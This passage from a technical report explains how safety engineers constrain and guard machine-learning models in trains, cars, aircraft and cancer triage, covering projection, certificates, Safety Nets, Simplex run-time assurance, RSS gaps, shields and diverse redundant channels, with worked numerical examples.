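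Changing what the model predicts is sometimes simpler. If the stopping distance on wet track must be at least the distance on dry track, the model can predict the dry distance and an extra distance for wet track, with any negative extra set to zero. Adding the two gives a wet distance that always obeys the rule.

Engineers can also build symmetries into a model. A *convolutional* layer, the standard component of image networks, applies the same small set of weights at every position, so shifting the image shifts the result to match. In practice this is only approximate, because images have borders and many networks skip positions to save time. For angles, a network can take the sine and cosine as input instead of the number of degrees. In degrees, −180° and 180° are at opposite ends of the scale although they are the same direction.

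Krishnapriyan and colleagues similarly needed their sine wave to have the same value at both ends of the interval, and they used another penalty to impose this. Feeding the network the sine and cosine of the position would have made the two values identical without a penalty.

A symmetry built into training or model structure must also hold for the correct decision. A mirrored photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but mirroring a road scene turns a left-turn arrow into a right-turn arrow and puts traffic on the wrong side of the road, so the correct driving decision can change.

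### Correcting the output

A more general method, called *projection*, leaves the network unchanged and adds a final step that replaces any forbidden output with the nearest permitted one. The nearest output is normally the one that requires the smallest sum of squared changes.

Suppose that a model predicts a train's stopping distance as 820 m on dry track and 790 m on wet track. The rule is that the wet distance must be at least the dry one. If *d* and *w* are the corrected distances, the correction has to minimise

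(*d* − 820)² + (*w* − 790)² subject to *w* ≥ *d*

The original pair breaks the rule, so the nearest permitted pair is on the boundary, where the two distances are equal. In that pair, both distances are the average of the original two, 805 m. Now suppose the true distances are 850 m and 900 m.

| | Dry | Wet | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distance | 850 m | 900 m | |
| Model | 820 m (30 m short) | 790 m (110 m short) | 81 m |
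| After projection | 805 m (45 m short) | 805 m (95 m short) | 74 m |
| Raising the wet figure only | 820 m (30 m short) | 820 m (80 m short) | 60 m |

The projected output obeys the rule and is more accurate on average, but both figures are still dangerously short and the dry one is now worse. If the train has 810 m of clear dry track ahead, the controller would brake harder or earlier given the original prediction of 820 m. Given the corrected prediction of 805 m, it would see no need to, and the train would need 40 m more than it has.

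The gain in average accuracy follows from the geometry of projection. When the permitted outputs form a *convex* set, meaning that any point on a straight line between two permitted points is also permitted, projection never increases the overall distance to a true answer inside the set. Developers can therefore show better compliance and lower mean squared error even when projection makes some individual outputs more dangerous. Correcting only in the cautious direction, as in the last row of the table, avoids shortening any prediction, but it cannot supply the missing 80 m because the rule contains no information about how long the distances should be.

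When a model has many outputs and rules, finding the best permitted answer requires an optimisation solver. In *Novel Techniques for Harnessing Symbolic and Structured Information into Machine Learning*, Silvestri (2024) reports that leaving the constraints to a solver worked much better than having a network learn the complete decision by trial and error.

Correction layers for logical rules work on scores instead of distances. For the rule that every pedestrian is a road user, the layer can raise the "road user" score to at least the "pedestrian" score. For the rule that a light cannot be both red and green, it can limit the green score to one minus the red score. If a light scores 0.9 for red and 0.8 for green, the layer lowers the green score to 0.1, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 reports only red.

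But the layer could instead keep the green score and lower the red one to 0.2, and the detector would then report a green light. Both versions guarantee compliance, but only the one that keeps the red score is safe when the light is really red. Someone has to choose which score to lower, and should do so based on the hazard rather than on which change is smaller. The correction step built for the ROAD-R videos requires the same choice.

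### Training with bounds on every cell

A penalty measures violations only at separate points, so it can miss violations between them. In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) instead calculate the worst possible violation over whole regions. They use this method to train *certificates*, functions that prove that a controlled system will probably reach its goal without entering an unsafe state.

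One of their examples is NASA's XV-15, an experimental aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and tilts its rotors to fly like an aeroplane. The controller has to take it from near-hover to forward flight despite random disturbances. A certificate assigns a number *V* to every state of the aircraft and must satisfy four conditions:

- *V* is never negative.
- *V* is at most 1 in every permitted starting state.
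- *V* is at least β in every unsafe state (β here is just a chosen number, not a speed).
- Outside the goal and the unsafe states, the expected value of *V* always falls as the aircraft moves.

If all four conditions hold, the probability of reaching the goal safely is at least 1 − 1/β. For β = 20, this is 95%, because a quantity that starts at 1 or less and falls on average has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 during a flight.

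To train a network that satisfies these conditions, Kong and colleagues divide the range of possible states into cells. For each cell, they use *interval arithmetic* to calculate guaranteed upper and lower limits on the network's output. For example, if x is between 1 and 2, then 3x − 2 must be between 1 and 4. They calculate limits on the rate at which *V* changes in the same way. Training reduces a loss that adds up the worst violations these limits allow. If the limits for a cell still allow a violation, the program splits the cell into smaller ones, which give tighter limits.

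If this loss reaches zero, the conditions hold at every point of every cell, which an ordinary penalty cannot guarantee. Otherwise, training ends without a certificate.

The disadvantage is the number of cells. These are the results for one family of test systems with a 95% guarantee:

| State variables | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
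| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

This method is practical for up to about five variables, which is real progress over an earlier method that ran out of memory at three, but a camera image has millions. The XV-15 example, with three variables, took 23 hours.

For larger systems, the researchers check a random sample of states instead and adjust only the network's last layer. With a million samples, a ten-variable system took 94 seconds. The conditions then hold, with extremely high confidence, for all but at most about one in 8,000 states, but the safety guarantee requires them to hold for every state. Every network the researchers checked that had received only ordinary training violated a condition on at least one sample.

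A 95% guarantee also permits up to one failure in 20, far more than the 10⁻⁴ per demand expected of a reactor protection system. Guaranteeing that rate would require β = 10,000. In simulations, all the controllers trained this way reached the goal every time, so their true failure rates may be much lower than the guarantee allows. Both the proof and the simulations depend on the equations of motion and the assumed disturbances being correct.

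### Safety Nets

If a neural network has a finite number of possible inputs, engineers can check its output for every one and store a correction wherever it is wrong. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) applies this method to aircraft collision avoidance. ACAS X, a new generation of collision-avoidance systems, selects its advice to pilots from huge precomputed tables. Even a heavily reduced table for horizontal manoeuvres needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while a current flight-management computer has about 512 MB. A neural network can compress the table but will get some entries wrong, and a wrong entry could direct a pilot towards the other aircraft.

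A *Safety Net* combines the network with a small table of corrections. The developers train the network on every entry in the full table, test it on the same entries, and store the correct advice for each one it gets wrong. In flight, the program rounds the situation to the nearest entry and uses the stored correction if there is one. Otherwise, it uses the network's answer. A less accurate network therefore needs more corrections, which makes the system larger but doesn't make its advice less correct.

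Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center built Safety Nets for two simplified public versions of the system: HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in total | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the table of mistakes | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
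| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

HCAS and VCAS would both fit in the flight computer. On a desktop processor, each returns a result in less than 0.1 milliseconds, and the system needs only one result per second. The reported memory savings, relative to 4 GiB, are almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS and slightly more than one for VCAS.

That comparison is too generous, because the 4 GiB belongs to a much larger system. HCAS has only five possible pieces of advice and VCAS nine, so one byte is more than enough to store the advice for each grid point. A plain table with one byte per point would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the Safety Nets meant to compress it. The VCAS Safety Net is so large because each stored mistake takes about 280 bytes. The researchers estimate that a more compact format would shrink it to about 20 MiB, which is smaller than the one-byte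 table but larger than a table that packed two answers into each byte.

The paper presents the work as a demonstration of the method and does not claim these sizes for a real ACAS X, which would have up to 1.2 billion states in each part of the system. Safety Nets may well save memory at that scale, but these results do not show that.

The guarantee of correctness covers only the grid points. HCAS uses 41 values for a full circle of directions, an average step of 9°. For anything between grid points, the program uses the nearest one, whereas the original tables blend the values of neighbouring points. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier Safety Net for which agreement was proved over whole regions rather than at points, but only for one pair of aircraft speeds and one value of the time to closest approach. "Correct" also means only that the advice matches the original table, including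 any mistakes in it.

A Safety Net is one kind of *verified surrogate*, a fast model that replaces a slower or larger calculation, with evidence of how closely the two agree. If the output is a distance, the surrogate does not need to match the trusted calculation exactly, as long as its answer is never shorter. Suppose engineers have an accurate but slow braking simulation, and have established that the stopping-distance model's predictions are never more than 110 m shorter than the simulation's. They can then add 110 m to every prediction. The figures of 820 m and 790 m become 930 m and 900 m, and neither is now shorter than the true distance. The new pair is safe, unlike the pair of 805 m, even though only the 805 m pair follows the rule that wet track needs at least as much distance as dry. With the added 110 m, trains on dry track will often brake earlier than necessary.

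### Choosing between soft and hard constraints

The choice depends mainly on how sure the experts are that the rule has no exceptions within the operational design domain, and on what happens if they are wrong.

With a soft constraint, data can overrule a mistaken rule, but only where there are enough data. Suppose that a model has *n* measurements of a stopping distance with an average of *a*, and that a penalty of weight λ pulls the prediction towards a value *b*. The prediction that minimises *n*(*y* − *a*)² + λ(*y* − *b*)² is

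*y* = (*na* + λ*b*)/(*n* + λ)

Suppose the measurements average 900 m, which is correct, but the experts' formula wrongly gives 800 m, and λ is 10. With 1,000 measurements the model predicts 899 m, so the mistake hardly matters. With two measurements it predicts 817 m. Wrong soft knowledge therefore does the most harm in rare conditions, where a test on typical data is least likely to reveal it. Correct soft knowledge also helps most in those conditions.

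Data can also outweigh a correct rule that is enforced only by a penalty. In the pneumonia project, thousands of records supported the conclusion that asthma lowers the risk of death, and a modest penalty would not have stopped the model from learning it. If experts know that the data are misleading in a particular way, they need a hard constraint or different data.

Wrong hard knowledge is more dangerous, because no amount of data can correct it. For example, a film of moisture on dirty rails can be more slippery than heavy rain, which washes them, so the rule that more water means a longer stopping distance can be wrong. Suppose the true distance is 1,100 m on damp rails and 900 m on soaked ones, and 90% of the wet-weather records come from soaked rails. If a model must follow the rule, its best fit to these records is 920 m for both conditions, which is 180 m too short on damp rails. A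 model without the constraint could have learned the right distances from the same records. Marra and colleagues warn that incorrect or overly strict constraints can degrade a model's performance.

Hard constraints are best reserved for rules that hold throughout the operational design domain and concern quantities the system measures or calculates directly, such as a maximum dose or speed. Tendencies and rules of thumb are better as soft constraints, with λ chosen by testing separately on the rare conditions. If experts disagree about whether an exception exists, it is safer to keep the rule soft and look for data on the disputed case.

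Neither type of constraint ensures that the model's internal labels mean what the experts intended. Marra and colleagues describe a car that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. Since both lead to the same action, a network can learn to represent pedestrians as red lights and still satisfy every rule about stopping. If engineers then reuse the network in an ambulance, which is allowed to pass red lights, the ambulance may not stop for pedestrians. Training on separately labelled pedestrians and lights reduces this risk but requires more labelling.

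Hard constraints on the output can also hide signs that a model is unreliable. If a model predicts a braking distance of 820 m on dry track and 790 m on wet, it is unreliable for that train, but projection changes both predictions to 805 m and removes the evidence. Engineers can avoid this by having the system keep the uncorrected output and record the size of each correction, so that it can use a more cautious braking distance when the correction is large.

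## Putting expert-written checks and fallbacks around a model

When a model's output needs a large correction, it may be safer to stop relying on the model for a while and have something else do its job. In the most common arrangement, the learned model proposes an action, a simpler component written by experts, called a runtime guard, checks it, and a fallback takes over if the action fails the check.

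A guard can work without knowledge of the model's internals, so engineers can put one around a model they bought or cannot interpret. It also handles inputs as they arrive, including ones no developer thought to test. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends guards as a complement to testing and proof.

### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers call this arrangement the *Simplex architecture*. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name to a 1998 paper. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the parts. A primary controller runs the machine and performs well, but nobody has fully verified it. When a monitor detects an imminent violation of the safety limits, a switch passes control to a backup controller, which engineers have verified but which may perform less well. The primary controller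 can be a neural network because safety depends on the other parts.

Adding checks and fallbacks only helps if they are simpler than the model. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, asks whether engineers can define a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the model. They clearly can for a speed limit, since the monitor only compares two numbers. But a monitor that checks whether a camera image contains a pedestrian must solve the same problem as the model.

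### Switching early enough

Engineers first have to define the safe region, which should contain only states from which the fallback can still avoid an accident. A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) only 10 m behind a lorry is outside this region even though it has not hit anything, because its brakes could not prevent a crash if the lorry braked hard.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), a set of formal driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017, gives a formula for one car following another. The smallest safe gap is

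*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)²/2*b* − *u*²/2*B*

Here *v* is the speed of the rear car and *u* is the speed of the front car. During the response time ρ, the rear car may still be accelerating at up to *a*, because the fallback has not yet taken effect. After that it brakes at *b* or more, while the front car brakes at no more than *B*. The table applies the formula to two cars both travelling at 20 m/s.

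| Assumptions | Smallest safe gap |
|---|---|
| ρ = 0.5 s, *a* = 2 m/s², *b* = 4 m/s², *B* = 8 m/s² | 40 m |
| The same, but the response takes 1 s | 57 m |
| The same as the first row, but the rear car brakes at only 3 m/s² | 59 m |
| The same as the first row, but the front car brakes at only 6 m/s² | 32 m |

If engineers choose the last row and the front car then brakes at 8 m/s², the guard will accept a gap that is 8 m too short. The proof behind the formula is sound, but it applies only to the values the engineers chose. Very cautious values also cause problems, because other drivers will keep moving into a 59 m gap. RSS also has rules about sideways distance, right of way and places with poor visibility, but a car that follows all of them can still be hit by another driver.

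For a machine with many possible actions, engineers can compute a *shield*, which removes the unsafe actions and lets the learned controller choose among the rest. They start from a simplified model of the machine and its surroundings and mark every state that is an accident. They then mark every state in which every available action could lead to a marked state, and repeat this step until it marks no new states. The shield permits only actions that keep the machine in unmarked states.

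Suppose a car moves along a row of cells towards a wall. At each step it can raise its speed by one, keep it or lower it by one, and it then moves forward by a number of cells equal to its new speed. At speed 3 with two free cells ahead, the car can't avoid a crash, because slowing to 2 uses up both cells and slowing to 1 at the next step takes it into the wall. At speed 2 with three free cells, the shield blocks only acceleration, since the car can keep its speed for one more step and still stop in time.

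Developers can also use a shield during training, so that a controller can learn by trial and error without having to cause accidents. The number of states limits the method. With 100 values for each variable, four variables give 100 million states and six give a trillion. Marra and colleagues add that looking further ahead can make the computation much harder, and that the guarantee depends on assumptions about perception and the environment.

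The system needs a separate rule for returning control from the fallback to the model. If the fallback takes over at a gap of 40 m and the model regains control at 41 m, the two may alternate several times a second, which engineers call *chattering*. A larger return threshold, such as 50 m, prevents most of this. The automated golf cart that Bloomfield and colleagues tested had the opposite problem. After one braking signal, even a mistaken one, it could not accelerate again until it had stopped completely.

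### Run-time assurance for aircraft

ASTM International, a standards organisation, published the first edition of F3269 in 2017 and a second in 2021. The standard applies the Simplex idea to aircraft and calls it *run-time assurance*. Nagarajan and colleagues describe the draft of the second edition, which several of them helped to write.

Under F3269, the monitor, the switch and the fallback need the same assurance level as the function they protect. If a failure of the learned function could be catastrophic, engineers must develop these three parts as rigorously as they would a conventional version of the function. The fallback may perform worse than the model, but it has to work safely everywhere the model operates.

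To establish this, the developers list the conditions in which they want to use the model, such as a range of speeds or a field of view. For each condition, they need a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a fallback that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, they must add it or forbid operation in that condition. For example, a parachute is not a fallback for a drone flying too low for it to open.

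The monitor can watch the model itself or the behaviour of the whole aircraft. In a German project for delivering cargo at low altitude, the monitor checks whether the aircraft leaves its permitted area, and ends the flight if it does. This check needs only a reliable position. Ending the flight is an acceptable fallback because the permitted area is unpopulated. In another example in the draft, an autopilot that keeps learning in flight has two fallbacks. The monitor limits its manoeuvres, and the pilot can disengage it or take the controls.

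F3269 also distinguishes assured data from unassured data, which nobody has shown to be reliable. The guard may not act directly on unassured data, so a separate part has to validate it first. This is manageable for airspeed, which several instruments can confirm, but much harder for a learned detector's list of nearby objects.

### A learned taxiing system

Cofer, of the aerospace company Collins, presented a demonstration based on the first edition of F3269. A neural network uses camera images to estimate how far an aircraft is from the centre line of a runway or taxiway, and that estimate guides the steering. The guard has to keep the aircraft on the paved surface without stopping it unnecessarily on the runway.

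Three monitors estimate the same distance by conventional methods. One adds up velocity measurements from GPS, another finds the painted line in an image by looking for edges, and the third adds up accelerations from the inertial sensors. A selector picks the distance from the monitor with the smallest estimated error. The guard uses that distance to predict where the aircraft will be and orders it to continue, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. A fourth monitor checks whether the current image resembles the training data, which helps the guard decide when to return to normal speed. The code for the selector and for the part that issues orders was generated automatically from formal specifications, with a proof that it matches them.

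The team tested the guard with networks they had deliberately trained badly. One was trained only on morning images and then had to taxi the aircraft at four in the afternoon, when the shadows were different. Another was trained only on afternoon images and had to taxi at noon. In the runs that Cofer shows, the guard intervened and kept the aircraft safe. He does not report the number of runs or a failure rate, so the demonstration shows that the design can work but not how often it would fail.

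The lighting test also favoured these monitors, because shadows can cause errors in a network that wasn't trained on them but don't affect GPS or inertial sensors. A worn or misleading centre line would be a harder test, because the edge-finding monitor might follow it too. That monitor also resets the position that the GPS monitor uses, and the inertial monitor starts from the best estimate of the other two, so a single error in the image could spread to all three.

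### SafetyNet

Better numbers exist for cars. Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, trained a driving planner on 300 hours of human driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco and added a rule-based layer. For each planned path, the layer checks three things:

- whether the car can physically follow the path, given limits on acceleration and steering
- whether the path is legal, for instance at red lights and stop signs
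- whether it comes too close to the predicted positions of other road users

If the path fails any check, the layer generates simple alternatives, such as keeping the current speed, keeping a distance or making an emergency stop. It applies the same checks to these and chooses the acceptable one closest to the original plan.

The researchers compared the planner with and without this layer in simulations based on 80 hours of other recorded driving.

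| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Planner alone | With rule-based layer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions (within 5 cm of something) | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
| Falling well behind the recorded human driver | 213.9 | 277.0 | +29.5% |

This is direct evidence that a guard can reduce dangerous failures, which most studies of built-in knowledge don't provide. The layer worked because the planner had cut corners and treated buses as if they were the size of cars, and simple geometry catches both mistakes. The layer also kept collisions low when the planner had trained on less than 50 hours of driving.

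The remaining rate, one collision every 217 miles, is very high. In one failure, the planner had already brought the car close to the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, and none of the alternatives left a comfortable distance. The rules had defined the safe region too broadly because they set no minimum distance from the line.

The team also drove more than 150 miles in central San Francisco with safety drivers on board. Even if there were no collisions, the 3/*n* bound would only put the collision rate below about 20 per 1,000 miles, which is higher than the simulated result. The rule-based layer was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time, so the fallback is a routine part of driving and its safety matters almost as much as the planner's.

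The 95% figure is based only on collisions with the road's edges and with objects that the car's perception system detected on the original drive. Each simulated scene consists of a map and those detected objects, and the planner and the rule-based layer both work from the same list. If the perception system missed a cyclist, the simulated car could drive through the cyclist's position and the simulator would not record a collision.

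### When the guard shares the model's perception

A guard cannot reject a path for passing through an object that has not been detected. Suppose that a planner makes 100 unsafe proposals in a million scenes. A guard that catches 95% of them leaves 5. But if 60 of the 100 happen because the perception system missed an object, and the guard uses the same perception system, the guard will miss those 60.

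| Unsafe proposals in a million scenes | Number | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object missing from the shared list | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Object on the list | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 38 | 62 |

The guard now catches only 38% of the unsafe proposals and leaves 62 in a million, over twelve times the 5 in a million that a 95% catch rate would leave. The 60% is an illustration, and the true share varies between systems. A simulation built from recorded perception output would show a 95% catch rate whatever the share was.

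In this example, adding a separate sensor would help more than improving the guard's rules. Perfect rules would catch every unsafe proposal involving a listed object, but would reduce the total only from 62 to 60. With the rules unchanged, a sensor that found half of the missing objects would reduce it from 62 to 33.5.

A separate sensor is not always available, so some engineers check whether a perception model's outputs are consistent with each other. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts a method from satellite navigation. A GPS receiver that picks up more satellites than it needs can test whether all their signals fit a single position. The landing system finds several features of the runway in an image, estimates the uncertainty of each, and tests whether they fit a single position of the aircraft. This should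 reveal one misplaced feature, but is much less likely to catch an error that moves all the features together, such as mistaking a parallel taxiway for the runway.

The same difficulty occurs in medicine. *EndoGov* (Dai, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that assigns patients with endometrial cancer to risk groups. Some rules in clinical guidelines override everything else. For example, a tumour with a mutation in the POLE gene belongs in the low-risk group even if it looks aggressive under the microscope. A model trained for average accuracy may break this rule, because such tumours are rare and their appearance suggests high risk.

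In EndoGov, separate AI components report on the tissue images, the molecular data and the clinical records, and another component applies the guideline to their reports. If a mandatory rule applies, that rule determines the result. A language model handles only the ambiguous cases, and using a different one did not change how well the system followed the mandatory rules.

On 541 patients, the system's accuracy was 94.3%, and it broke a mandatory rule in 0.93% of the cases that involved one. Dai and colleagues traced the remaining safety failures mainly to the detection of molecular findings. If the molecular component misses a mutation, the system never applies the rule about it. On a second set of 95 patients, accuracy was 84.2%, compared with less than 31% for neural networks transferred without retraining. But the correct answers for that set came from the guideline, so the comparison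 measures agreement with the guideline and gives little evidence about patient outcomes.

The POLE rule also differs from most guards in that it makes the decision less cautious. Emergency braking after a false detection usually causes a delay, but a false report of a POLE mutation could put a patient with a dangerous tumour in the low-risk group, where she might receive too little treatment. Rules that lower the estimated risk therefore need stronger evidence to take effect than rules that raise it.

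### Rule-based stacks in production cars

Carmakers have begun to sell cars with a similar arrangement. The Mercedes-Benz CLA uses driving software from the chip company NVIDIA. NVIDIA says a learned system does most of the driving, with a "parallel classical safety stack". A *stack* is all the software from the sensors to the controls. The CLA offers only level 2 assistance, so a human driver has to supervise it and acts as another fallback.

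NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, explained the switch at a trade show in January 2026. TechInformed's *CES 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang unveils autonomous vehicle and robotics push* quotes him as saying that when the system is not very confident, an evaluator decides that "we go back to a simpler, safer guardrail system". If the switch relied on confidence alone, it would not react when the learned stack was confident but wrong. NVIDIA also says that the classical stack keeps the car within defined safety limits, which suggests that the evaluator uses other checks too.

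How much the two stacks share matters more. According to Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026), Huang said NVIDIA had trained its learned system end to end, from camera images to control commands. Such a system doesn't have to produce a list of objects, so the classical stack needs its own way of finding them. In a second post about the CLA, NVIDIA claims redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. If that is right, the classical stack could catch some of the 60 cases in the example that a guard with shared perception would miss. It could still miss the same objects as the learned stack if both used the same cameras in fog.

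Mercedes-Benz plans to use its S-Class as the basis for a future robotaxi, according to IT-Online's *At 140 years old, Mercedes-Benz unveils Nvidia-powered S-Class* (2026). The car combines cameras, radar and lidar (a laser range-finder) with the two stacks. At level 4, it has to handle its own failures within its operational design domain, without a driver to step in.

NVIDIA's two posts about the CLA give no failure or intervention rates for either stack. They cite the car's five-star rating from Euro NCAP, which tests crash protection and features such as emergency braking. The rating covers the whole car, so it cannot show how much the second stack contributes.

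### False interventions and unsafe fallbacks

The earlier figure of 5 in a million is based on the assumption that the guard never intervenes without a reason and the fallback always works. Suppose the guard also intervenes in one out of 1,000 safe scenes. That makes about 1,000 false interventions in a million scenes, compared with 95 justified ones. If one false intervention in 100 creates a new danger, for instance because the car behind cannot stop in time, the guard adds 10 dangerous events. If the fallback fails in one out of 10 justified interventions, another 9.5 dangerous events remain on average.

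| Dangerous events in a million scenes | Number |
|---|---|
| Unsafe proposals that the guard misses | 5 |
| Justified interventions in which the fallback fails | 9.5 |
| False interventions that create a danger | 10 |
| Total | 24.5 |

The guard still cuts the original 100 dangerous events by three quarters, but it leaves almost five times as many as its catch rate implies. If it intervened wrongly in one scene out of 100, the false interventions alone would cause 100 dangerous events, and the system would be safer without it.

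In this example, fewer than one in ten of the guard's interventions is justified, and a driver or pilot who notices this may start to override the guard or switch it off.

Engineers can reduce false interventions by requiring several warnings in a row, as Bloomfield and colleagues propose for the golf cart. Its sensors sometimes registered a stationary object as too close when the object was at a safe distance. If 1% of camera frames gave a false warning, three in a row would occur about once in a million if the errors were independent, but errors in consecutive frames seldom are. Waiting for two more frames also takes 0.2 seconds at ten frames a second, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 4 m. The response time in the RSS formula has to include that delay.

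Stopping is the most common fallback for ground vehicles, but it is unsafe on a level crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) uses a version of ACAS Xu, the ACAS X system for unmanned aircraft, as a fallback for groups of up to 15 aircraft, although most analysis of ACAS Xu has covered only two. In the larger groups, each aircraft runs a copy of the system against every other one and follows the advice about the closest, but turning away from the closest may lead it towards another. Because the fallback may therefore give unsafe commands too, the paper checks its outputs during flight. In a test with three aircraft, this approach kept them apart even though some of the fallback's outputs were unsafe.

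### Retraining a guarded model

One aim of F3269 is to let developers update the learned function after certification with few changes to the approval. This is reasonable if the guard can stop every dangerous action, because safety then doesn't depend on the model. But if the guard only catches a measured share of them, updates are risky because that share was measured with a particular model and may differ for a new one. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that a retrained network may no longer compensate for certain failures of another channel, even if its average performance improves.

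In the example with shared perception, the planner made 100 unsafe proposals in a million scenes. Of these, 60 involved missing objects, and 62 of the 100 got past the guard. Suppose retraining reduces the unsafe proposals involving listed objects from 40 to 10, but the new planner drives faster and makes 70 involving missing objects. The planner now makes 80 unsafe proposals instead of 100. However, the guard catches 9.5 of the 10 and none of the 70, so the number that get past it rises from 62 to 70.5, making the system as a whole more dangerous.

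## Choosing different models and combining their outputs

A guard that uses the same perception system as the planner cannot stop a car from hitting an object that the system missed. A second complete channel that detects objects in a different way might prevent the collision. Engineers then have to decide how the channels should differ and what the car should do when their outputs conflict.

### What to vary

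Each way of making channels different can remove some common causes, but leaves others in place.

| What differs | Common cause it can remove | What the channels may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed (starting weights and order of the training examples) | An unlucky training run | Data, labels, architecture and sensors |
| Training data | A gap or a batch of wrong labels in one data set | Public data and labelling instructions |
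| Architecture | A weakness of one network design | Data, labels and pretrained parts |
| Learning objective | A loss that neglects one kind of error | Data and labels |
| Input view | Glare on one lens, or an object hidden from one angle | Fog, darkness and often the model itself |
| Sensor type | Conditions that defeat one kind of sensor | Labels, maps and the software that aligns the sensors |
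| Development team | One team's bugs and misunderstandings | Specification, public data and software libraries |

Channels developed separately can still share sources of error that are easy to overlook. Two companies that have never been in contact may train on the same public driving videos. Many developers also start from *pretrained weights*, meaning they adapt a network that someone else has trained on a large collection of images. If that network responds poorly to some kind of object, every model adapted from it may do the same.

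Models with different names can still be similar. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) combined detectors including RetinaNet and FCOS, which both use a ResNet-50 network to extract features from the image. They found that detectors from the same family tended to make the same errors.

Using different sensors removes more common causes of failure than using different networks does. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, builds one system that uses only cameras and another that uses radar and lidar. But models that use different sensors can still share training labels. If people draw boxes on camera images and developers copy those boxes to the lidar data, a pedestrian too poorly lit to see in the image will be unlabelled in both datasets.

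Separate teams working from the same specification share its errors and ambiguities, and *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that they may all misinterpret it in the same way. A learned model's specification includes the labelling instructions. If these leave out people on scooters, every team may train a detector that misses them. Teams can also vary who or what writes the conventional code. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) recommends pairing a program written by a person with one generated by a language model, although people increasingly write code with AI assistance.

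Each channel should be reliable as well as different from the others, since an engineer can always obtain a very different channel by choosing a bad one. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) notes that weak programs may fail fairly independently and still form an unreliable system.

### Deep ensembles

A *deep ensemble* is a set of networks with the same architecture, trained separately from different random starting weights. The system usually averages their outputs. This form of diversity takes the least work to develop, because the developers only have to run the same training program several times.

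The networks differ because a large network can fit its training data in many ways, and the starting weights influence which of these training reaches. *Deep Ensembles* (2019) compares separately trained networks with variants made from one trained network, for instance by switching off random neurons. The variants can have quite different weights but still make similar predictions, while the predictions of separately trained networks differ more.

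Disagreement among the members of an ensemble about an input is a useful warning that the data did not determine the answer. Agreement is less informative, because misleading data can lead every member to the same mistake. For example, five networks trained on the pneumonia records would probably all learn that asthma lowers the risk of death.

Developers can add some variety by giving each network its own random sample of the training examples, a method called *bagging*. A sample of the same size as the original set, drawn with replacement, contains about 63% of the original examples. A few wrong labels will therefore be absent from some of the samples, but a systematic labelling mistake will be in all of them. *Diversity and Generalization in Neural Network Ensembles* (2021) also lists changing the training settings or the *optimiser*, the procedure that adjusts the weights, as ways to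 add variety.

### Training models to disagree

Random seeds and samples leave the differences between models to chance. Developers can instead use forced diversity, by training the models together with a loss that rewards different outputs:

loss = average error of the models − γ × spread of their outputs

When models predict a number, averaging their predictions can reduce the error. The squared error of the average equals the models' average squared error minus their spread, which is the average squared distance of the predictions from their mean. Suppose a train's true stopping distance is 900 m and two models predict 860 m and 920 m. Their squared errors average 1,000 m² and their spread is 900 m², so the average prediction of 890 m has a squared error of 100 m².

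The weight γ has to stay well below 1. At 1, the loss is the error of the average, so predictions of 400 m and 1,400 m would have zero loss if the true value were 900 m. Neither model could then do the job alone, as each channel must, and losing one would be disastrous.

Rewarding models for choosing different labels for the same training image rewards errors, because each image has only one correct label. Some methods therefore reward differences only in the scores that models give to the wrong labels. Others reward disagreement on unlabelled images that are unlike the training data.

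*Diversity and Generalization in Neural Network Ensembles* criticises most losses that reward diversity for having no theoretical connection to the ensemble's error on new data. These losses also average the reward over many inputs, so they share the weakness of rule penalties and may do little about the rare inputs on which all the models fail. Training the models together also adds a common cause of failure, since a bug in the training program can affect all of them.

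### Rules for combining answers

Suppose three obstacle detectors each miss 100 out of a million obstacles, with any two sharing 20 misses and all three sharing 10. Suppose also that their false alarms in a million clear scenes overlap in the same way. The table shows the result of each rule.

| Rule for braking | Misses an obstacle if | Misses | Brakes falsely if | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
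| One detector alone | It misses | 100 | It gives a false alarm | 100 |
| Either of two alarms | Both miss | 20 | At least one gives a false alarm | 180 |
| Both of two alarm | At least one misses | 180 | Both give a false alarm | 20 |
| At least two of three alarm | At least two miss | 40 | At least two give a false alarm | 40 |
| Any of three alarms | All three miss | 10 | At least one gives a false alarm | 250 |

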